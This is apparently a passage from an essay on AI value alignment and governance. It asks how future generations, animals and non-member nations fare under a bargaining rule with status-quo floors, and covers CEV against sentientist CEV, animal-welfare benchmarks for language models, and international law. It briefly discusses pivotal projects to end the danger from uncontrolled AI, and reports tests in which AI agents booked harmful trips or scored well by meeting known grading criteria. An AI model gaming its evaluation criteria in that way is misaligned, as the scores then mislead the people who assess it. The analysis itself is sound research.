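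A veto would also prevent the others from ignoring the representative. In the Kochi experiment, about 70% of the representatives favoured the sustainable option in the end. If opinions had stayed the same, a veto over option A would have secured the sustainable option in roughly that share of groups, compared with the actual 60%. A veto would not have helped in the other 30%, where the representative did not favour that option.

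Future people can't correct or dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong. Two honest representatives could disagree about whether 800 lives worth 9 are better than 1,000 lives worth 8, and no future person could settle the matter. A preference model for future people has the same weakness, but its designer can at least publish it for others to test. A human representative can respond to things the designer missed, but it's harder to predict what they will block.

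A veto also protects a bad status quo. If the farms are already draining the aquifer, rejecting every plan lets the draining continue. Walker's energy review is partly about making things happen faster, and a veto can't speed up the building of a wind farm. A representative for the valley would therefore need the right to propose plans as well as reject them.

Strong powers can also provoke a backlash. Israel once had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation, and two academics told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that this power led to the post's abolition after a single term. Designers could make a representative's veto over a controller much harder to remove, but that would also make it harder to remove a mistaken or corrupt representative.

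As a middle course between advice and a veto, the committee recommended that the next Welsh Government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. The court would make the final decision. In the valley, a representative could similarly suspend a plan while independent reviewers checked it against a written floor on groundwater. Without that floor, the reviewers would have only their own guesses about future people to set against the representative's. A suspension makes most sense for plans that are hard to undo. If plan B is delayed for a year and turns out to be safe, the farms and the city lose a year of gains, whereas a depleted aquifer may take many generations to refill.

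## Animals whose interests count only through human concern

A controller can observe the animals that live near it today, but not people who will live two centuries from now. Still, a bargain among humans usually includes no preference model for either group, so animals' interests affect the outcome only if a party to the bargain cares about them.

Suppose a plan gives a stakeholder 3 points but reduces animal welfare by 100 points, and the stakeholder weights animal losses at 0.02. The plan scores 3 − 0.02 × 100 = +1 for the stakeholder, so it meets the floor. The stakeholder cares about the animals, and the preference model records that concern correctly, but the plan still goes ahead. The floor would block it only if the weight exceeded 0.03.

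Now suppose the harm is part of the status quo and somebody proposes to undo it. The animals would regain their 100 points and the stakeholder would lose 3. The change scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the floor blocks it. A stakeholder whose concern is too weak to prevent the harm can therefore veto the repair.

A stakeholder who cares more about animals could compensate the first stakeholder for the repair. If a second stakeholder gives animals a weight of 0.04, the repair is worth 4 points to it. If the two can transfer benefits one for one, the second can give the first 2 points. The first then ends up 1 point ahead and the second 2 points ahead, so the repair meets the floor.

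Weak concern also protects animals more when a less harmful plan is almost as good for the stakeholder. Suppose a variant of the original plan gives the stakeholder 2.9 points instead of 3 and reduces the animals' loss to 10. With a weight of 0.02 on that loss, the variant scores 2.7 and the original scores 1, so a maximiser picks the variant. It would do so at any weight above about 0.0011. A satisficer with a target of 1 would accept either plan.

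A single score for a large group can hide a minority's strong concern for animals. If 90% of the members give the animals' interests a weight of 0.02 and the rest give them 0.1, the average weight is 0.028. The plan then scores +0.2 for the group and passes, although each member of the minority ends up 7 points worse off.

### Would wiser humans care enough?

The weight of 0.02 describes people as they are now. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would instead follow people's idealised wishes, which might include far more concern for animals. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives his reasons for starting from humans alone.

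Yudkowsky points out that people could be wrong to think that mammals matter a great deal, and including mammals in the process might make that mistake permanent. If mammals do matter, idealised humans should work this out and protect them. Extrapolated animals might also have alarming preferences. In his example, they outvote the humans and choose to become God-Emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

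He puts more weight on an argument about fairness. Not everyone cares about animals, and the programmers have no particular reason to favour the values of those who do. People who want to protect animals should therefore give up some of their own influence to do so, as the second stakeholder did to secure the repair. Without this argument, the other two could also justify excluding the rest of humanity. The people building the AI could say that everyone else might have alarming preferences, and that their own idealised values would look after everyone else if everyone else mattered.

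Living humans are also a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Animals don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw support.

Yudkowsky expects a small minority to be able to protect animals, because he doubts that most people would gain much from hurting them once superintelligence exists. Suppose 5 people in 100 object to eating meat, and the system adds up everyone's gains and losses. To outweigh the other 95, each objector has to lose more than 19 times what each of the others gains. If the others gain 3 points each, each objector has to lose more than 57. If good substitutes have reduced that gain to 0.01, a loss of 0.2 is enough.

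Yudkowsky also considers a case in which this fails. Suppose 90% of people, even after idealisation, would accept a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy it enough to override the minority. He suggests letting the idealised values of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's values that would disregard others' welfare if they had unchecked power. This might protect animals too, but the contributors are also human, so the protection would depend on their concern for animals.

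A utilitarian critique titled *CEV* argues that including only living humans is arbitrary, since this leaves out animals, the dead and people who might have been born.

### Moret's case for including all sentient beings

Moret proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV) in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. Under SCEV, the AI would do what all sentient beings would agree they want if they could reflect for much longer and in better circumstances. Sentient beings are those that can have good or bad experiences, and they may include future digital minds as well as animals.

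Moret's argument begins with two imaginary versions of CEV. One extrapolates only the values of the chief executive whose company builds the AI, and the other only those of men. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everyone equally. We would still reject such a proposal if we could include everyone, because the people left out would depend on that possibility coming true. Moret thinks animals are in the same position under CEV, and in more danger. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and factory farming shows how much suffering they will cause other species for a small benefit.

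The possible harm is also much larger. A civilisation that neglected animals might spread wild ecosystems to other planets, or run detailed simulations full of suffering creatures. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and wild populations can go on suffering for generations without anyone sustaining them. Moret therefore wants to include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

Under SCEV, an AI would act at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist then, including new beings once they come into existence. Moret rejects the simpler goal of satisfying everyone who will exist after an action, because the AI could achieve it by creating vast numbers of digital minds that are very easy to please.

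Moret answers three objections:

- **Predators.** Including wolves might give the AI violent goals. Moret replies that their potential victims would be included too, and that a victim's wish to escape extreme suffering is about the strongest wish any being can have.
- **Democracy.** Most people would probably vote against SCEV. Moret replies that everyone affected has a claim to representation, and that CEV already includes young children and people who have never heard of AI, although they have no power over the project either.
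- **Identity.** Roman Yampolskiy has argued that extrapolation would in effect replace present-day humans with an enhanced version. Moret replies that the AI would apply the changes to models of minds, and leave the minds themselves alone.

Moret concludes that there are strong reasons to prefer SCEV to CEV, but that other reasons may outweigh them. An AI designed to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to detect that they were suffering. Pressing for SCEV against people who prefer CEV could also cause a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

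One reader of the paper called its argument circular, because animal suffering is a reason to include animals in CEV only if animals already matter morally. Moret acknowledged assuming that they do, and said the paper addresses people who agree but think CEV needn't include animals.

Defenders of CEV have also argued that the participants should be those who have to cooperate, and that participants who care about animals can still protect them. They warn that if vegans insist on adding animals, believers on adding God and environmentalists on adding trees, the agreement may collapse and leave the most powerful to decide. This is a serious practical objection to SCEV. But if only those with bargaining power get a vote, it's hard to see why all humans would get an equal one. A critic of CEV in the same debate expected heads of state and AI companies to end up with far more influence than other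 people.

### When insects outnumber everyone

One of Moret's readers estimated that the world has about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million per person. Even if an ant's interests counted for only a millionth of a person's, ants would outweigh humanity by 2.5 to 1. Moret replied that each being's interests should be multiplied by the probability that it is sentient, and that the strength of those interests matters too. The reader then asked what would happen if biologists proved that dust mites were sentient. The resources that support one human could support millions of ants, so an AI that weighted ants and humans equally might phase humans out. Moret thought this unlikely because SCEV is designed to find outcomes that respect as many wishes as possible, but admitted being less confident in the proposal after the exchange.

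Tyler John faced the same objection to "deep democracy", a system meant to respond to every person's values and how strongly they hold them. A commenter found it arbitrary to include only humans, but said that including every being with good or bad experiences would make human interests negligible. John replied that any choice of members is a value judgement, so people have to argue about whom to include. The existing voters can then extend standing to others. If only adult humans vote, but the system registers the strength of their preferences, those who care a great deal about animals can give them correspondingly large standing.

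John's approach still starts from human concern, but voters could act on that concern by giving animals a lasting seat. The animals' protection would then no longer depend on how much each stakeholder cared about a particular plan.

The worry about ants arises when interests are added up, and a floor doesn't add them up. If each ant has its own floor, a single ant can block a plan, and since digging almost any well kills some ants, the controller can do very little. If all ants count as one stakeholder, their numbers stop mattering, but together they have as much power to block plans as a city does. Somebody also has to decide how to score a plan that destroys one colony and helps another.

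### Farmed animals, wild animals and the baseline

Many farmed animals already live very badly, so a status-quo floor would do little for them even if they were counted as stakeholders. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola et al., 2025) reports that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year, often after a fraction of their natural lifespan, as well as over 100 billion farmed fish.

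The alternative is a fixed welfare minimum, which requires a certain quality of life whatever happens today. In this invented example, 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the animal:

| Change | Welfare today | Welfare after | Status-quo floor | Fixed minimum of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs get cheaper and hens stay in crowded cages | −20 | −20 | Passes | Fails |
| Hens get more space | −20 | −8 | Passes | Fails |
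| Hens move to a good free-range farm | −20 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Deer lose half their woodland | 5 | 1 | Fails | Passes |

The status-quo floor would permit the first change even if cheaper eggs led farmers to keep twice as many hens in the same cages. The fixed minimum prevents this, but it also rejects the extra space, which would leave the hens at −20. And it allows the deer's lives to get much worse.

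A designer could combine the rules, so that no plan may lower an animal's welfare and any plan that leaves an animal below the minimum must raise its welfare. This would reject the first and last changes and allow the other two. But humans have floors as well. If giving hens more space lowers a stakeholder's welfare by 3 points and their concern for the hens raises it by only 2, the stakeholder's floor blocks the improvement unless somebody compensates them.

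A fixed minimum also helps farmed animals because it applies to whichever animals exist, which avoids the non-identity problem. That problem takes generations to become severe for humans but only months for chickens raised for meat, because they live for only a few weeks.

It also avoids comparisons between species, because a hen's welfare has to reach a standard set for hens. Weighing hens against people requires an exchange rate, and one estimate puts a person's capacity for welfare anywhere from equal to a chicken's to about 100,000 times as large.

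Preserving today's conditions protects wild animals' habitat, but it also preserves the hunger, disease and predation there. Moret cites work suggesting that suffering may outweigh everything good in most wild animals' lives. If so, a controller that keeps a forest as it is would allow a great deal of suffering to continue.

Giving each wild animal a floor wouldn't solve this, because many improvements for one species are losses for another. Protecting hares from foxes, for example, starves the foxes. One of Moret's critics supports wiping out the guinea worm, which causes people agonising pain, even if the worm is sentient, and counting it as a stakeholder could prevent that. A welfare minimum could instead require too much intervention, obliging the controller to feed predators, treat diseases and control populations across whole ecosystems, which nobody knows how to do safely. Until somebody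 does, a floor on habitat is probably the better rule for wild animals, even though it preserves some suffering, because habitat is much harder to restore than to leave alone.

### How AI systems treat animals now

Researchers who test AI systems for harm to animals also have to choose a baseline. According to Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, the first version of the benchmark treated legal but harmful practices, such as intensive farming, as neutral. It also penalised answers that might help people break the law, even to rescue animals. A model could therefore score well by refusing to engage or by deferring to the law.

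The second version, since renamed ANIMA, drops this baseline and has an AI judge assess answers on 13 criteria, such as whether they acknowledge evidence of sentience or suggest less harmful options. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, Grok-4-fast 0.704 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.650. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.555 to 0.723 after extra training on about 3,000 synthetic examples, so developers could probably raise these scores with little effort. But models given the criteria can score near 100%, so a high score may only show that a model has learned to meet them.

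Other tests suggest that models have absorbed people's uneven concern for different animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist (discriminating against animals because of their species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They judged 49% of the statements about fur wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat. These figures suggest that a preference model trained on ordinary human judgements would give farmed animals little weight. They don't show that the models reason badly, since many people would also see nothing wrong with the jacket.

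*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to a view about animal welfare under pressure. Each conversation began with an everyday request, such as help choosing a collar that sprays citrus at a barking dog. The next message asked directly about welfare, and three more pushed back, for example by appealing to cost or tradition. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.76 for holding its position, GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.31.

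Across seven models, scores averaged 0.60 for companion animals, 0.52 for wild animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates. But when only the species in a scenario changed, scores differed by just 0.027 on average, so much of the gap may come from the situations in which each kind of animal appears. The scores are also uncertain because, on a sample of 40 conversations, three expert reviewers barely agreed with one another, and the AI judge's scores for holding a position were on average 0.27 higher than theirs.

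A model's answers to questions don't establish what it will do as an agent. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book trips for users who never mentioned animals. In one of the 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent choosing at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 at only 19%.

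The comparison with chance exaggerates the models' indifference, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to each request, so an agent that follows the request will book it. But harm gets past a floor in the same way in practice. The user gets the spectacle and the travel company makes a sale, so both parties represented in the decision are satisfied, even though the bull, which is not represented, is harmed.

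In a second version, the agents worked for a company that says it cares about the people, animals and places a trip affects. The instructions didn't mention bullfights or tell the agents what to book, but the share of harmless bookings rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points, with an average of 48. In effect, the company had become a stakeholder that gives animals some weight. Some of the improvement may reflect a general tendency to follow instructions, but a stakeholder's concern also relies on that tendency to affect what the agents book.

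Models also did better on activities whose welfare problems had received more attention in web searches, news and Wikipedia, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across the scenarios. They avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. With only 13 scenarios this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that animals benefit mainly where people have already objected on their behalf.

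### Developers' principles and official codes

Some developers and regulators now mention animals explicitly. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) reports that the constitution Anthropic uses to guide Claude refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". Claude models did best in the pressure test and the travel test, but neither experiment isolated the effect of the constitution. Even the best model in the travel test did no better than chance unless the company in the scenario cared about animals.

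Animal Ethics considers equal weight for all sentient beings hard to achieve at present, so it proposes a smaller first step: AI systems should avoid causing significant suffering whenever they can do so without significantly sacrificing their other goals. In the opening example, an AI system following this rule would choose the variant that is 0.1 points worse for the stakeholder and spares the animals 90, even if the stakeholder gave animals no weight. The rule would do less for animals in factory farms if better conditions were expensive.

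Outside pressure on developers is growing too. Faunalytics publishes *CompassionBench*, a public leaderboard of how well leading models reason about animal welfare, partly to push AI companies to take the subject seriously. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further by identifying non-human welfare as a systemic risk, as Brazilek and colleagues point out. How much this protects farmed animals depends on the baseline a developer uses to assess the risk. If a model helps a factory farm run more efficiently and leaves the hens no worse off, it adds little risk compared with today's conditions, but the hens' treatment still falls far short of a welfare minimum.

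## Nations outside the agreement

Animals and people who aren't born yet can't take part in a negotiation. States can, but most of them have had little say in how the world governs AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) includes a count of the countries that had joined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 68 countries had joined at least one, though 44 of these had joined only one or two. The remaining 118 had joined none, and almost all of them were in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean:

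| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| African | 48 of 54 |

The choice of initiatives affects these figures. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. The count also leaves out UN agreements, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, on which every member state had a say. Most of the initiatives were statements of principle, so a country outside them missed a chance to shape the principles but didn't necessarily lose anything else.

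### Who takes part in 2026

The UN has since set up two bodies with much wider membership. One, a scientific panel of 40 people from all five UN regions, reviews the evidence on AI. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every member state. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* web page. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue gives every country "a seat at the table", quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

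The Dialogue gives participants much less power than a bargain with a floor would, because they can discuss an AI project but can't stop it. Its future is also uncertain. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found little common ground on rules in countries' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. The paper judged universal access to AI to be the topic most likely to produce commitments.

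In the consultations before the meeting, governments also put building up countries' own capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first. A coalition that tried to protect absent countries by guessing what they want could easily write a preference model that scores their safety from an AI disaster but omits their access to computing power. Unlike the omissions that affect future people, this one is easy to correct, because the coalition can ask the absent countries what they want.

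Practical cooperation is happening in smaller groups. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and 29 to the agreement establishing China's World AI Cooperation Organization. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). None of these groups is building a single controller to act for its members, but their memberships show which countries would probably join if one did.

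Proposals for governing superintelligence can start with even fewer countries. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures recommends but doesn't predict, describes the United States and China agreeing in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Other countries would know what was happening and could share in the technology, although two governments had made the central deal.

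### What a seat would change

Suppose two countries plan a joint AI project that would leave each of them 4 points better off than the status quo and a third country 10 points worse off. Neither member falls below its floor, so the project goes ahead, even though the three countries together lose 2 points. If the third country had a seat with its own floor, it would block the project. The members couldn't compensate it enough to win its agreement, because it would need at least 10 points and they gain only 8 between them.

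If the outsider would lose 6 points instead, the members can pay it 3 points each, which brings it back to its baseline and leaves each of them 1 point ahead. The project still goes ahead, and the seat changes only who bears the loss. The Nash bargaining solution would set the total payment slightly higher, at about 6.67 points, leaving each of the three countries two-thirds of a point ahead.

A seat can also lead the members to a less harmful plan. In the river valley, plan B gives the farms and the city a combined 9 points, but the country downstream loses 6. Plan A gives the farms and the city a combined 6 points, and the country downstream loses nothing. If the parties can trade points one for one, compensating the country downstream for plan B would leave the farms and the city only 3 points, so they do better by switching to plan A.

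All this depends on measuring the outsider's loss correctly. Unlike animals and future people, a state can report its own losses, but it can also exaggerate them. If it would lose 6 points and claims 8, the members have to hand over their entire gain. If it claims 9, the project fails although all three countries could have benefited. If the members estimate the loss themselves, they have an incentive to understate it. They could put the loss at 3, pay 3 and conclude that the outsider's floor holds, when the outsider is still 3 points worse off. Some losses, such as a loss of military security, may be impossible to make up with money.

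Some outsiders can insist on being included because the coalition needs something from them. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, notes that countries other than the United States and China have important roles in the chip supply chain, in building data centres, and as neutral parties who could verify an agreement. A country that can offer none of these has to rely on the members' goodwill or on the law.

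### What the law offers an outsider

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that hasn't consented to it. A country outside the coalition therefore has no legal duty to obey, say, the members' cap on computing power. But the rule doesn't protect it from the effects of what members do on their own territory, and it normally can't enforce the promises they make to one another. The members may choose to give outsiders rights, and the Convention presumes that outsiders accept them, so a coalition could write a floor for everyone else into its own treaty.

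Customary international law gives outsiders more protection. Its rules grow out of states' general practice and bind states whatever treaties they have signed. One rule requires each state to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to the environment of other states. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied this rule to climate change in an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly.

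The court said that the customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties. A state outside the treaties may be able to meet its duties by cooperating with the members as fully as a member would. If it doesn't, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that this matters because countries can leave the treaties, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement.

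In that part of the opinion, the state outside the treaties is a possible source of harm, whereas the outsider in the coalition example is a victim, but the duty covers both situations. The court also said that full compliance with the climate treaties suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that a state has substantially met its customary duties. By the same reasoning, an AI coalition that polluted a neighbour's river couldn't defend itself just by showing that it had followed its own treaty.

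States must meet the duty with due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably expected of them in the circumstances. They must regulate private companies as well as their own agencies, and assess the risk of activities that may cause significant harm across a border. Sometimes they must also notify and consult the countries at risk. The standard is stricter for states with greater capabilities and for harms that are more likely or more serious. If the farms, the city and their controller were real, their government would probably have to study plan B's downstream effects before anyone started the pumps.

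### How close this comes to a floor

The duty protects outsiders better than a status-quo floor does in two ways. It applies to every state, so nobody has to put the victim on a list. It also requires governments to look for harm. A controller with a floor checks only the scores it has, but a state has to seek out the scientific information it needs and can't ignore plausible signs of danger just because the evidence is incomplete. It must also consider the combined effect of its own and others' activities, even if each one is harmless by itself.

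In other respects the duty is much weaker. It covers only significant harm, so an outsider may have to put up with smaller losses. It also requires only effort, so a state that has taken all the measures within its power isn't responsible if the harm happens anyway. Consultation gives the outsider a hearing but no general right to block the project.

The biggest gap may be in what the duty covers. The 2025 opinion is about the environment, so it bears on the emissions from a coalition's data centres but not directly on most of what an AI system might do to other countries. The court's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case set out a broader principle, which forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers could try to apply that principle to an AI-run cyberattack. But if a coalition's AI makes goods so cheaply that it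 ruins another country's main export industry, the coalition may not have violated any right, however far that country falls below its baseline.

Enforcement is difficult too. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) explains that the advisory opinion isn't binding, although the legal principles it clarifies are. To get a binding judgment, a country has to sue, and the court can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. Neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction over disputes in general.

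The opinion helps an outsider that does reach a court. The court said that an injured state can sue any one of the states responsible without suing the rest. A state that has suffered no injury can still demand an end to a breach of the duty to protect the climate, though it can't claim compensation for itself. A court can order the state at fault to end the violation, repair the damage or pay for it. To win compensation, the injured state has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and its loss. The court rejected the argument that such a link is impossible to prove for climate change, but accepted that it is harder to prove than for local pollution.

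A small chance of having to pay compensation may not deter a harmful project. In the first coalition example, the members gain 8 points and would owe 10 if the outsider sued successfully. They still profit on average if the outsider's chance of winning and collecting the money is below 80%. A floor would stop the project before it began, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after at least some of the damage. This difference matters most when the damage is permanent, and the court noted that environmental harm is often hard to reverse.

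### The case for a smaller coalition

Bringing in every affected country takes time and may fail. If each of the UN's 193 members has an independent 1% chance of refusing a deal, the chance that all accept is about 14%, compared with 93% for a group of seven. In practice, countries influence one another and negotiators can change the terms, so these figures only illustrate how quickly unanimity becomes unlikely as a group grows.

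Delay can also hurt the outsiders it is meant to protect. Suppose a coalition has a safety plan that would leave an outsider 6 points worse off but remove a 2% annual risk of an AI catastrophe, in which that outsider would lose 100 points. If the coalition waits until the outsider has a seat, it will compensate the outsider in full. The outsider's expected loss from a one-year wait is 2 points, so it is better off if the coalition waits. With a five-year wait, the expected loss is about 9.6 points, so the outsider is better off if the coalition acts immediately. The two options are about equal when the wait is three years.

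Outsiders may also gain from the plan, for example through new medicines or a lower risk of war, but with an unrestricted veto they could still hold it up. Suppose the members gain 8 points in total and ten outsiders lose nothing. If each outsider demands 1 point for its signature, the demands total 10, more than the members gain, and the plan collapses although it would have harmed nobody. A floor prevents this if someone impartial measures the losses, because a country that loses nothing has no grounds to object. The danger of obstruction is therefore a better argument against unrestricted vetoes than against a floor for outsiders.

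Even a small coalition can be slow to form. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. A coalition to control the most powerful AI therefore needs both countries, which find it very hard to agree. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both at present. The United States has no incentive to limit its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

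In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple discusses "pivotal processes", projects powerful enough to end the danger from uncontrolled AI. Because such a project needs dangerous capabilities, he argues that countries must negotiate and agree on its objectives, though without creating a world government. He also wants limits on computing power that apply almost everywhere, with monitoring to enforce them. A country left out of the negotiations would have to live with both the project and the limits. But he doesn't specify how many countries must agree, and the Open Agency Architecture doesn't specify who would belong to its founding coalition.

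Dalrymple's thesis for his ARIA programme takes a more gradual approach. He planned to start with workshops and shared research, particularly with countries whose citizens don't need security clearance to do sensitive research in Britain. The thesis also includes a simple model of when rival powers would commit to using superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. On his assumptions, if the safe route takes less than 15 years and meanwhile delivers more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, each power does best by cooperating as long as it expects the others to do the same. A country that couldn't build such AI doesn't face this choice, so the agreement could be stable without its consent, even if the resulting system affected it greatly.

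How many countries need a seat depends partly on what the coalition intends to do. If the members only slow down their own AI development, outsiders mainly risk waiting longer for its benefits, and it would be hard to justify delaying the agreement until all 193 countries consent. But a system that manages rivers or energy across borders could take away things outsiders already have. A small coalition could still begin such a project, but it should first record the outsiders' baseline, ask independent reviewers to estimate their losses, and set aside the compensation. In the example where the outsider loses 6 points, the members could put all 6 into a fund before starting and still gain 1 point each, and the outsider wouldn't have to win a lawsuit to be compensated.
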